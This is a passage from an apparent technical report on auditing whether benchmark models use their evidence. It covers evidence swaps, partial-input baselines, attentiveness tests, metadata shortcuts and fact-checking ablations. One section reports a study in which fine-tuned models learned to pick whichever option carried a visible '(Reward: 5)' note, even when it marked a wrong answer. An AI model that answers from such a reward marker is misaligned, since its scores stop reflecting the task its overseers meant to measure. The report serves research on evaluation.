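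*Video-Oasis* is good evidence that video benchmarks contain many questions that don't test what their builders intended, but it can't show how many of those questions a metadata screen would miss. Lim and colleagues ran neither a metadata screen nor a swap of videos between questions, and they used metadata mainly to describe the questions they didn't flag. The closest they came to a screen was counting the correct answer positions among those questions. Always choosing option A would be right 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for random guessing, so answer position barely helps in guessing the answer. But the count leaves out the flagged questions, which are the ones a screen would need to catch.

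A benchmark can also have a clearly positive ΔEvi overall and still contain a group of questions for which the evidence hardly matters. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, tested twenty video models on MVBench, one of the benchmarks in *Video-Oasis*, with the original videos and with a black screen. Accuracy on questions about object attributes depended strongly on the video, while accuracy on temporal reasoning questions was nearly the same with the black screen. An auditor who already has a task-type field for the metadata screen can find such groups by calculating ΔEvi for each task type.

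## Whether models rely on the predictable part of an item

Even if part of an item is enough to predict the label, models trained on the benchmark may still use the rest. In the redundant benchmark, the metadata was enough to predict every answer, but one of the two readers still relied entirely on the passages. To find out which reader a real model resembles, an auditor has to change part of the input and see whether the model's answers change.

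In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the model to a person learning a task from examples. If the examples lack their context, the person can only learn the clues in what remains, but the same person may learn the task properly from complete examples, even though the clues are still there.

### Editing the context by hand

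Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on SNLI and on δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They trained RoBERTa on each dataset twice, once with complete items and once without the context. On SNLI, the model trained on only the hypothesis scored 70 percent, and the model trained on complete items scored 91 percent. On δ-SNLI, the scores were 65 and 82 percent.

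The premise probably accounts for most of the full model's extra 21 points on SNLI. But the gap doesn't show what the model does on items where the hypothesis alone leads to the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore picked items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise so that a different label became correct.

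One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original caption, the girl was walking the ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise, she was on the ox's back in the middle of the Sahara, which changed the label to entailment. A model that had learned to label this hypothesis a contradiction regardless of the premise would get the new pair wrong.

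One of the two researchers wrote 600 such edits, half for each dataset. The other labeled them without seeing the intended labels, and the second researcher's labels agreed substantially with the intended ones. The SNLI half has 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes. The full model's accuracy on them was as follows.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
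|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The average is 73 percent (own calculation), and the model scored 75 to 76 percent on δ-SNLI. A word-based model trained on complete items got only 16 percent of the SNLI edits right, so single words or short phrases in the new premises did not reveal the answers.

The low score for changes from neutral to entailment is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 items, its 95 percent interval is about 0.29 to 0.56 (own calculation), well below the other five scores. The model got 90 percent of the changes from contradiction to entailment right, so entailment itself is not too difficult for it. More likely, something about neutral hypotheses is a strong cue that the new premise often failed to override.

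Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on a partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not show that it is. Their evidence comes from one model and two closely related datasets, though the language models in Shao's study also lost 26 to 37 points on SNLI when the premises were swapped.

### Swapping one part and counting changed answers

Editing by hand is slow. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, replaces the edits with random swaps:

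1. Give the model complete items and keep those where its answer asserts a relation between the two parts, such as "entailment" or "contradiction". Drop those it calls "neutral".
2. Replace one part, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen item. Do this five times per item.
3. Count how often the answer changes. The percentage is the model's attentiveness to the replaced part.

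A model that ignores the premise never changes its answer and scores zero. The score depends only on the model's answers before and after the swap and, unlike ΔEvi, doesn't use the benchmark's labels.

The test assumes that two randomly paired texts are unrelated, so the original answer no longer fits. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped items by hand from each of ten datasets, and the assumption held for 92 to 100 percent of them. On SNLI it held for only 70 percent, because a man in one caption can be the man in another, so they left SNLI out.

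The next table gives results for five of the ten datasets and twelve models, two sizes from each of six families. WANLI and RTE are natural language inference datasets, like MNLI. In QQP and PAWS, the task is to decide whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing. Attentiveness is missing for a few models on datasets where they did no better than chance.

| Dataset | Majority rate | Accuracy from one part | Attentiveness to the other part |
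|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.4 | 56.4–61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 74.3–78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 52.0–63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 49.0–55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 53.9–58.6 | 78.7–100 |

The full models had clearly lower attentiveness on MNLI than elsewhere. The lowest, 46.9 percent, came from a model that had barely learned the task, scoring 60.9 percent with the premise and 56.4 percent without it. The other eleven models changed between 64.3 and 81.8 percent of their answers when the premise was replaced with one unrelated to the hypothesis, so they used the premise on most items but ignored it on a sizable minority.

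In QQP and PAWS, how well part of an item predicts the label is a poor guide to whether models rely on that part. One question from a QQP pair predicts the label up to 15.6 points better than the majority rate, yet every model changed at least 97 percent of its answers after the swap. On PAWS, the larger RoBERTa model kept about a fifth of its answers, even though one sentence from a pair barely predicts the label.

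The paper's most striking contrast is on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A question-only model scored as high as 98.5 percent, while full models changed their answers about 98 percent of the time. But the question-only model also received the answer, which Elazar and colleagues inserted at a random place in an unrelated passage for the model to find. This is probably easier than the real task, because the answer stands out from the text around it. The same type of model scored only 89.6 percent with the real passages. QQP is therefore the better example of a dataset where part of the item predicts the label but models still use the rest.

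In five of the six model families, the larger model was more accurate on MNLI but less attentive to the premise (this report's comparison of the published scores). Giving GPT-3 three worked examples per label in its prompt, instead of none, also raised its accuracy on MNLI from 53.7 to 77.4 percent and lowered its attentiveness from 92.9 to 62.0 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized some of the benchmark.

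They also retrained the larger T5 model on MNLI with swapped pairs added to the training data and labeled "neutral". Its attentiveness rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its accuracy on the ordinary test items stayed at 89.3 percent. The original and retrained models are a real counterpart to the two readers of the redundant benchmark, since both get the same benchmark score. However, the retrained model was trained on the kind of swap that the test uses, and spotting an unrelated premise is easier than reasoning from a relevant one.

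### Newer models

The models in both studies are now several generations old. More recent tests also give mixed results, and whether a model relies on the predictable part seems to depend heavily on how much the evidence reveals.

Brilli and Georgila tested Claude Opus 5 on 96 questions from LitQA2, a benchmark about biology research, each with a passage that supports the answer. They removed words from the passage in steps, with and without hiding the names of the genes and other entities in the question.

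| Share of passage removed | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 33% | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 66% | 86.5 | 77.1 |
| All | 53.1 | 39.6 |

Without the passage, hiding the names lowered the score by 13.5 points, so the questions contain information a model can exploit. With the full passage, hiding the names did not change whether any answer was right. The model evidently used the passage when it was there and fell back on the names as the passage was removed.

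A model's habit of guessing the usual answer is easier to detect when that answer is wrong. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about generated pictures that defy expectations, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. People answered 96.04 percent of the questions correctly, and the strongest model about 60 percent. Each question had five options, so 60 percent is far above chance, and the model must have used the pictures considerably. Its shortfall relative to people is consistent with relying on what is usual, but strange pictures may also be harder for a model to interpret.

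The predictable part of an item can be in the evidence itself. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photo. Without the photo, the models fell to near chance, so the question alone reveals little about the answer. Lan and colleagues then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated in photos that had contained it. The right answer was now always "no", but six of the models still answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 percent of the questions. They apparently inferred the object from the rest of the scene, as one might infer a glove from a baseball field. These are fairly small open models, and the highest figure comes from the oldest of them, LLaVA-1.5.

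A high partial-input score may also reflect real ability. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. All twelve models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent right on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of the models wrote before answering ARC items. In some, the model relied on a superficial cue, as when one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one.

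Working out a hidden question from four options is a skill, though not the one the benchmark is meant to measure. A partial-input score can therefore be high even when the dataset has no defect that its builder could remove. The reasoning texts may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but the texts passed three standard checks. In one, the researchers planted an obvious clue in the options, and the texts mentioned it.

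### Metadata that the model can see

The tests described so far change the evidence or withhold part of the item. The reverse test changes only the metadata, which requires that the model sees it.

Metadata are visible if they appear in the model's input, such as a source name printed above a passage, and invisible if they exist only in the auditor's files, such as the template that generated a question. A metadata screen uses only the fields and the labels, so it treats both kinds alike. But a model can respond directly to a visible field, while an invisible field can affect its answer only through traces in the text.

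Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, studied the extreme case of a visible field that always reveals the answer. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. During training, the right option carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong option "(Reward: 0)". All the training answers were correct, so a model could succeed either by answering the question or by choosing the option marked 5.

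Jia and Wu then moved the 5 to a wrong option, and the models chose that option on 97 to 100 percent of the items. Without the notes, the same models answered 72 to 78 percent of the questions correctly on average, so they could answer most of the questions but followed the notes instead. An auditor who only deleted the notes would have seen good accuracy and missed this reliance on them.

Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "reward" followed the misplaced note just as often, so the word "reward" was not responsible. Telling the models to ignore the note did not help either. In a separate test with that instruction, two of the models still followed the note on 97 and 100 percent of the items.

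As a control, Jia and Wu trained models on the same questions without notes. These models followed a misplaced note on 12 to 16 percent of items in the main comparison and on up to 32 percent in other runs. A model trained on general instructions instead, which had never seen such notes, followed them 59.7 percent of the time. Some of the tendency to follow notes may therefore have existed before the models were trained on the questions, and training without notes may have suppressed it while training with reliable notes left it in place.

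The note's reliability during training made a large difference. On ARC, the Qwen3 model followed 94.6 percent of misplaced notes when the training note was always right, but only 5.3 percent when it marked the right option half the time. A metadata screen would flag even the less reliable note, since it is about twice as accurate as guessing among four options, but the model had learned to answer the questions and largely ignored it.

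The damage was greater on school mathematics problems, where accuracy without the notes was 81 to 87 percent after training with half-reliable notes but only 32 to 41 percent after training with perfect ones. Jia and Wu can't say why the two tasks differ, because the tasks also used different training settings. They did not measure how often such fields occur in real training data. They advise looking first at the visible fields that best predict the answer, then moving or removing each one while keeping the question fixed.

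### Source labels in fact-checking

Some visible metadata are meant to influence the model. For example, fact-checking systems may label each source as more or less reliable, and a sensible reader would take this into account. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* that these labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, while the verdict should depend on what the evidence says.

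Su and colleagues' test, TrustSwap, covers 1,584 claims from three datasets. It swaps the labels "high" and "low" and keeps all the evidence and source names the same. They compare the model's verdict, stated confidence and request for more evidence before and after the swap. For verdicts, they count only items where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two versions.

Confidence and requests for more evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the verdicts also changed, on 4 to 23 percent of the confident items for models based on Qwen3 and on 16 to 50 percent for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. In one example, official figures from a US immigration agency supported a claim about its deportations of gang members. When the agency's label changed from high to low, the verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information".

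Most of the changes in verdict were to or from "not enough information". For the smaller Qwen3 model after fine-tuning, the share was 78 percent, and the rest were reversals between "supported" and "refuted". Su and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to judge a claim because all its sources are unreliable is defensible. A reversal is harder to defend when the exchange lowers the trust in every highly rated source together, because that gives no reason to prefer the opposite verdict.

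Some reversals may be due to instability. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first could look like bias. They recommend comparing every targeted change with a harmless edit of similar size.

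Su and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this kind. On their main dataset, 74 percent of the items with high or low labels had at least one high label and no low ones (own calculation). The exchange lowers trust on these items. For the fine-tuned smaller model, they accounted for 95 percent of the switches to "not enough information", well above their share, so the model was reacting to the lower labels. But they accounted for 74 percent of the reversals, the same as their share. General sensitivity to changes in the prompt could produce that pattern, although these items' share of the confident items may be slightly different.

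Instability can't plausibly explain Jia and Wu's result, because it wouldn't lead a model to choose the marked wrong option almost every time. In the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, instability makes a model look more attentive, because an answer that changes for no good reason still counts as attention.

Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's reliance on visible metadata even when training doesn't directly reward that reliance. Su and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, citing evidence and using the right format. The share of verdicts that changed on the main dataset rose from 10.5 to 15.0 percent, while accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.1 percent. All of the increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", and reversals became rarer.

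The training data may have contributed, because every training claim with a low-trust source was labeled "refuted". A metadata screen that stores only the most common label could have missed this pattern. Before resampling, 67.8 percent of all training claims were labeled "refuted", so the screen might have stored that label for claims with reliable sources as well.

Stating the rule in the prompt raised the share of changed verdicts for the fine-tuned smaller model from 8.9 to 20.0 percent, and almost all of the increase involved "not enough information" verdicts. This is probably because the prompt also included advice to ask for more evidence instead of committing to a verdict when only low-trust sources were available. Training on each claim with both the original and the exchanged labels worked better for the smaller model, cutting the share of changed verdicts by 7 to 35 percent in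 four of six settings. It had no detectable benefit for the larger model.

### Metadata that the model cannot see

An auditor can't run such a test on a field the model doesn't see. Changing the template name in a spreadsheet doesn't change the prompt, so it can't affect the model's answer. Shao's changes to the answer type test whether the labeling rule, rather than the model, depends on that field.

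How much a metadata field that a model can't see could help it depends on how well the text reveals that field. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common templates, and 90 percent of the items from one are true and 10 percent of the items from the other are true. A metadata screen that uses the template as its field scores 90 percent. If a model identifies the template correctly for 80 percent of items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, it can use this shortcut to score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 percent. If it can only guess the template at random, the shortcut gives it 50 percent (own calculation). An auditor can estimate how well the text reveals the field by training a classifier to predict the field from the text that the model sees.

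To test whether a model uses the traces, the auditor has to edit the text that carries them. Balepur and colleagues did this with an ARC question that asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. No metadata field recorded which option was the odd one out. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

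A model may also fail to use a field it can see. In Brilli and Georgila's gene and disease test, Claude Opus 5 could see the field marking rare diseases, but with the names hidden it did worse than the simple classifier that used only that field. The classifier had learned from other items which value of the field went with success, while Claude had to judge each case without that training.

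## Why the result depends on which model reads the evidence

Evidence affects a score only if the model can use it. ΔEvi therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model, and the same benchmark can give very different values with different models, as Shao's results for SNLI show.

| Reader | ΔEvi on SNLI | Standard deviation across shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | −0.010 | 0.005 |
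| ELECTRA-small | 0.2558 | 0.0039 |
| SciBERT | 0.2639 | 0.0061 |
| DistilBERT | 0.2954 | 0.0051 |
| BERT | 0.3671 | 0.0036 |

All the readers except the first are small language models from 2018 to 2020. An auditor who saw only the first row would conclude that SNLI's labels don't depend on the premises. The other rows contradict this, which is why Shao's decision rule is to try stronger readers after a result near zero.

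### A reader that cannot compare two texts

Logistic regression adds up the weights of the words it sees, so a premise pushes the answer toward the same label whatever the hypothesis is. Suppose one premise describes a man asleep on a bench and another describes a man running a race. Each appears once with the hypothesis "The man is resting" and once with "The man is moving fast". Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the amounts by which the two premises favor entailment over contradiction, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the amounts for the two hypotheses. To label all four pairs correctly, the classifier needs

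*a*₁ + *b*₁ > 0 and *a*₂ + *b*₂ > 0 (the two entailments)

*a*₁ + *b*₂ < 0 and *a*₂ + *b*₁ < 0 (the two contradictions)

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four amounts must be positive, but adding the last two shows that it must be negative. No weights can meet all four conditions, so the classifier gets at most three of the four pairs right (own derivation). A language model processes the two texts together and can respond to their combination.

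SNLI's premises don't predict the label on their own, because each caption comes with one hypothesis for each label. SciBERT scored 0.3365 from the premise alone, which is about chance. A classifier that only adds up words therefore gets no useful information from the premise, so changing the premise doesn't lower its score. Its score can drop only where the evidence alone hints at the label, which may be why Shao's classifier lost 13 points on FEVER.

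The language models also differ from one another. BERT's ΔEvi is 0.11 higher than ELECTRA-small's, a gap far larger than the variation between shuffles. Shao doesn't report how accurate the models were with the right premises, so BERT may have relied more on the premises or may have been the better model overall. A perfect reader that called every swapped pair "neutral" would have a ΔEvi of about 0.67 (own calculation), and even BERT's value is only a little over half of that.

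Despite the positive results, SNLI still has its known weakness, which is that models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. SciBERT scored 59.75 percent this way, so the premises can add at most about 40 points for any model (own calculation), and a system that scores 60 percent may not have used the premises at all. Shao's SciBERT figure probably understates the problem, because the RoBERTa model that Srikanth and Rudinger trained on hypotheses reached 70 percent. Shao concludes that SNLI is sensitive to its evidence but still has a strong signal in the hypotheses.

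### When nearly every label is the same

On the test that Shao rebuilt from HotpotQA, using stronger models to read the evidence did not change the result. For BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small, ΔEvi was at most 0.002, or about one question in 600. The evidence for each question was all the Wikipedia paragraphs that a search retrieved. Shao's rule labeled 578 questions "FULL" and the other 22 "CONFLICT".

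A baseline that saw only the question scored 0.975, which sounds like strong evidence that the question gives away the answer. In numbers of questions, it looks much weaker (own calculations):

| Reader | Correct answers out of 600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "FULL" | 578 | 0.963 |
| Sees only the question | 585 | 0.975 |
| Perfect | 600 | 1.000 |

The question-only baseline gets only seven more questions right than a constant answer does. If it got ten rare-label questions right and three common-label questions wrong, the difference would not be significant at the 5 percent level (own calculation, exact two-sided test). The skewed labels account for nearly all of the baseline's score, although Shao calls this benchmark "question-dominant".

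That leaves 15 questions on which the evidence could improve on the baseline. Suppose a reader answers the other 585 from the question and uses the paragraphs to get five of the 15 right. If it gets all five wrong after the swap, ΔEvi is 0.008 and the exact test gives *p* = 0.06. A single shuffle would give a significant result only if the reader lost six correct answers, or 40 percent of the 15 (own calculations).

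A model that took the label entirely from the paragraphs would be easier to detect. Its ΔEvi would be about 0.07, because the swap would also give some "FULL" questions the paragraphs of a "CONFLICT" question (own calculation). But always answering "FULL" is already right 96 percent of the time, so training does little to make a model rely on the paragraphs. Shao suspects that the language models collapsed into always answering "FULL".

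The near-zero result could therefore mean that the labels don't depend on the paragraphs, or that no model learned to use them. The first explanation is plausible because two of the rule's three inputs, question type and answer type, are often clear from the question. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need training and test sets with equal numbers of each label. If "CONFLICT" is as common in the rest of HotpotQA as in this sample, the full dataset has about 4,100 such questions (own calculation), which would be plenty for both sets.

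### Removing the evidence that a fact-checker cites

Larger models may also do well without the evidence because they already know the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fact-checking models depend on the evidence they cite. The model gets a claim and a set of sentences, labels the claim and cites the sentences that justify the label. The researchers remove the cited sentences and ask again, and do this four times. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information". That label is scored as wrong, as it is after a swap.

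Their measure of the first reaction is called immediate sensitivity:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

Here *a*₀ is the accuracy before any removal and *a*₁ is the accuracy after the first removal. Expressed as a percentage, the value is 100 when no correct answers remain and 0 when accuracy did not change. The next table gives the results on FEVER. The accuracies after removal were calculated for this report from the published scores.

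| Model | Accuracy at first | After one removal | After four removals | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.18 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 10.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.66 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.06 |

The two fine-tuned models are almost equally accurate but react in opposite ways when the evidence is removed. For the last row, Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the right label, and once without the relevant sentences, labeled "not enough information".

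### How much of this is memory

Deng and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that models without special training rely more on memory than on the evidence. GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of its correct answers after one removal and more than three quarters after four.

Memory doesn't explain the differences between the Llama models well either. All three started with the same knowledge. Standard fine-tuning may have added a few facts, but hardly enough to raise accuracy from 46.7 to 85.8 percent when the model doesn't see the cited evidence.

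A more likely cause is that the standard model never learned to abstain. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's unverifiable claims because finding documents for them would have required a separate retrieval system, whose quality could have affected the results. Every training example for the standard model was therefore labeled "supported" or "refuted". The other training method added examples of abstaining, so the two models differ both in whether they saw claims without their evidence during training and in whether "not enough information" was ever the right answer. Training a standard model on the unverifiable claims as well would help separate the two effects.

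Always giving a verdict can't fully explain the standard model's result. Guessing between two equally common labels would be right half the time and give an immediate sensitivity of about 48 instead of 10.75 (own calculation). The model still had some information about the right answer. It may have remembered the fact, used clues in the claim's wording, or found evidence in the remaining sentences. Deng and colleagues don't report its accuracy from the claim alone, which would have shown how much those sentences contributed.

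Those sentences could well contain evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify a label, not every sentence that would, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that removal can leave other evidence behind. This may explain part of what each model retained, but probably not why the standard model retained the most. It had cited 85 percent of the marked evidence, compared with 69 percent for the untuned Llama model, so the first removal should have left it with less evidence.

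Another study suggests that the remaining text or the prompt matters a lot. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) gave the same Llama model claims without evidence and asked for answers grounded in evidence. In all but one case, it answered "not enough information" or failed to use the required format. Qwen3-8B answered "not enough information" every time. The test used only 64 claims from each of three datasets, and as Chen and Li point out, a model that abstains may still know the answer. Even so, if memory alone had produced the verdicts that Llama kept in Deng and colleagues' test, it should have produced some here too.

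Deng and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. As they removed evidence, the untuned model's state moved toward its state when it saw only the claim, which they interpret as a return to memory. But a prompt with less evidence is also more similar to a prompt with none, so some such movement is likely regardless of what the model relies on.

The score of 99.06 shows that the model checks whether relevant evidence is present. A model that made this check and then took its verdict from memory would get the same score. Editing the evidence so that the opposite verdict becomes correct would show whether the model takes its verdict from the evidence or from memory.

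Learning to abstain can also lower accuracy. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate with isolated sentences as evidence, the model trained with evidence removed scored 74.86 percent and the standard model 84.45 percent. The test had no unverifiable claims, so every abstention counted as wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from reasonable abstentions, where the evidence was too thin for a verdict.

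### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

Some fact-checking benchmarks also score the evidence, to avoid giving credit for unsupported answers. FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables, gives a point only if the answer is right and the submitted evidence includes a complete set of the marked passages. Chen and Li examined what a higher FEVEROUS score means.

Chen and Li trained four copies of the language model DeBERTa and gave them evidence for the same 7,890 claims, first from an older retrieval system and then from a newer one. The joint score rose by 9.61 points, but answer accuracy rose by only 1.96. They then combined the answers from each condition with the evidence from the other and scored all four combinations.

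| Evidence the model read | Joint score with older evidence submitted | Joint score with newer evidence submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| Newer | 32.94 | 42.02 |

The score rises by 7.92 points in the first row, where the answers stay the same, and by 9.08 in the second. Most of the gain therefore came from submitting better evidence for answers the models were already giving. That is a real improvement in retrieval, which the score is meant to reward, but it doesn't show that the models read the evidence better.

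These models never answered "not enough information", so they got no points on the 501 claims with that label. The split could differ for a model that handles all three labels. Chen and Li's method needs only the saved answers and evidence from both conditions, with no further model runs.

### When the evidence is not there

With SNLI, useful evidence looked useless because the reader was weak. In other benchmarks, the text doesn't contain enough evidence for even the best reader. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied interviews used to test whether models can detect symptoms of depression. The labels come from clinical questionnaires, which may cover things the interview never mentions. A model can correctly predict that someone has no trouble sleeping even though nobody asked about sleep.

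Xu and colleagues checked 2,744 combinations of a participant and a symptom and found that the text lacked sufficient evidence for 82.8 percent of them. The evidence was sufficient for 74.1 percent of the combinations from a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but for only 1.9 percent of those from the English set E-DAIC, where a careful reader would have to abstain almost every time.

They then tested three inexpensive models with four kinds of prompt on 87 of these combinations. Depending on the model and prompt, 69.2 to 96.9 percent of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence. With the simplest prompt, each model got 52 right, and 81 to 83 percent of those lacked sufficient evidence. About the same share of the whole benchmark lacks it, so the models were apparently not much more likely to be right when the evidence was sufficient.

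Asking the models for a supporting quotation did not help. Letting them abstain when the text was insufficient reduced the number of unsupported correct answers, but 69 to 78 percent of their remaining correct answers lacked support.

The percentages depend on a strict standard for evidence that a symptom is absent. Xu and colleagues combined the judgments of several language models, and under the combined judgments, the evidence was never sufficient to rule a symptom out, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. This doesn't account for the whole gap, because evidence was also insufficient for 76.0 percent of the combinations in which the questionnaire recorded the symptom. When people judged a sample of 120 combinations, the average share of correct predictions without support was 79.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent under the automated standard.

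Xu and colleagues stress that a correct answer without support doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have guessed the most common label or drawn a reasonable inference from weak hints. Swapping the evidence could help distinguish these, since only the inference would normally change with the interview.

### Current models

Recent models can depend heavily on evidence when they haven't learned the answer. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, tested eleven models, including four recent versions of Claude, on questions about Mexican financial regulation. On the 98 questions whose retrieved text contained the full answer, seven models answered every question correctly and the worst answered 95 correctly. Without the text, and with the option to abstain, accuracy was between 16 and 36 percent. Language models judged both the evidence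 and the answers, and no expert in the field has checked them.

All the models scored about the same with the text, and removing it lowered their scores by 63 to 81 points. The drops differ almost entirely because some models answered more questions correctly without the text. A model that learned more regulations in training loses fewer points, even if it uses the text equally well.

In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), by contrast, the models had similar accuracy without a search tool, but search added 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 points for gpt-oss-120b, so they differed in how well they found and used the evidence. An auditor needs scores both with and without evidence to tell whether a difference between two readers comes from how well they find and use evidence or from what they can answer without it.

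When a model does know the answer, the instructions affect how far it follows the evidence. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added a passage edited to support a wrong answer. One prompt allowed the model to trust its own knowledge over the passage, and the other told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer, with ranges covering three positions of the edit in the text.

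| Model | Own knowledge allowed | Documents come first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.8–9.3% | 19.9–20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8–8.4% | 12.6–19.1% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 19.3–31.2% | 28.8–48.8% |

One instruction can therefore make the same model, given the same passages, look more or less dependent on evidence. Shao recommends that auditors report which kind of reader they used and, for models that follow instructions, the prompt. In the table, the stronger models were also harder to mislead, so a low rate of following the evidence can be a sign of knowledge rather than careless reading.

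Models differ just as much in how readily they abstain. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5 to 11.3 percent of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that have no answer in the passage, while open models without fine-tuning answered 28.9 to 51.1 percent. A swap turns most items into unanswerable questions like these, so a model's readiness to abstain also affects its ΔEvi.

An unhelpful search can also make a model fail questions it could answer without searching. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 percent of the questions right in at least one of four attempts without searching. That fell to 8.0 percent when it searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the answer. All the models in this test did worse with such a search than with none.

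Current models differ in how well they use evidence, even when they have all of it. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about long documents when they get exactly the right pages and when they get search results. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost little accuracy when the search found all the right pages and much more when it missed some. The Gemini models lost a lot of accuracy even when the search found all the right pages, often citing the right page but taking a wrong value from it.

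## What a large drop after the swap does not prove

Shao uses FEVER as a positive control for the swap. Every reader's accuracy fell, and the language models lost far more than the word-based classifier.

| Reader | ΔEvi on FEVER | Standard deviation across shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.13 | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.6423 | 0.0028 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.6428 | 0.0042 |
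| SciBERT, two training runs | 0.6580 and 0.6338 | 0.0025 and 0.0038 |
| BERT | 0.6813 | 0.0022 |

These results show that it matters which passage comes with a claim, but not that the models check the claim against the passage. Shao lists this as a limitation, noting that the audit doesn't measure the quality of a model's reasoning.

### Noticing a change of topic

After the swap, one model abstained on at least 99 percent of the items, which is the sensible response to an unrelated passage. But a reader can decide to abstain just by noticing that the topics differ, without working out what either text says about its topic.

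Suppose a reader abstains whenever the topics differ and otherwise gives a verdict from memory or from the claim's wording. Suppose also that a third of the claims have the label "not enough information" and come with unrelated text. If the reader gets a share *p* of the other claims right, then

Acc_full = 1/3 + 2*p*/3

Acc_shuf = 1/3

ΔEvi = 2*p*/3

The same equations hold for a careful reader that checks every claim. ΔEvi depends on how many verdicts were right before the swap, whatever the reader based them on (own derivation).

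A ΔEvi of 0.63 requires a *p* of about 0.95, which is probably more than a small model could achieve from the claims' wording. But it could still produce a large ΔEvi. The fine-tuned Llama model that still scored 85.8 percent after researchers removed the evidence it had cited would have a ΔEvi of 0.57 if it also abstained on unrelated text (own calculation). BERT's 0.68 is slightly above 2/3, the formula's maximum, so the labels in Shao's sample were probably not exactly balanced.

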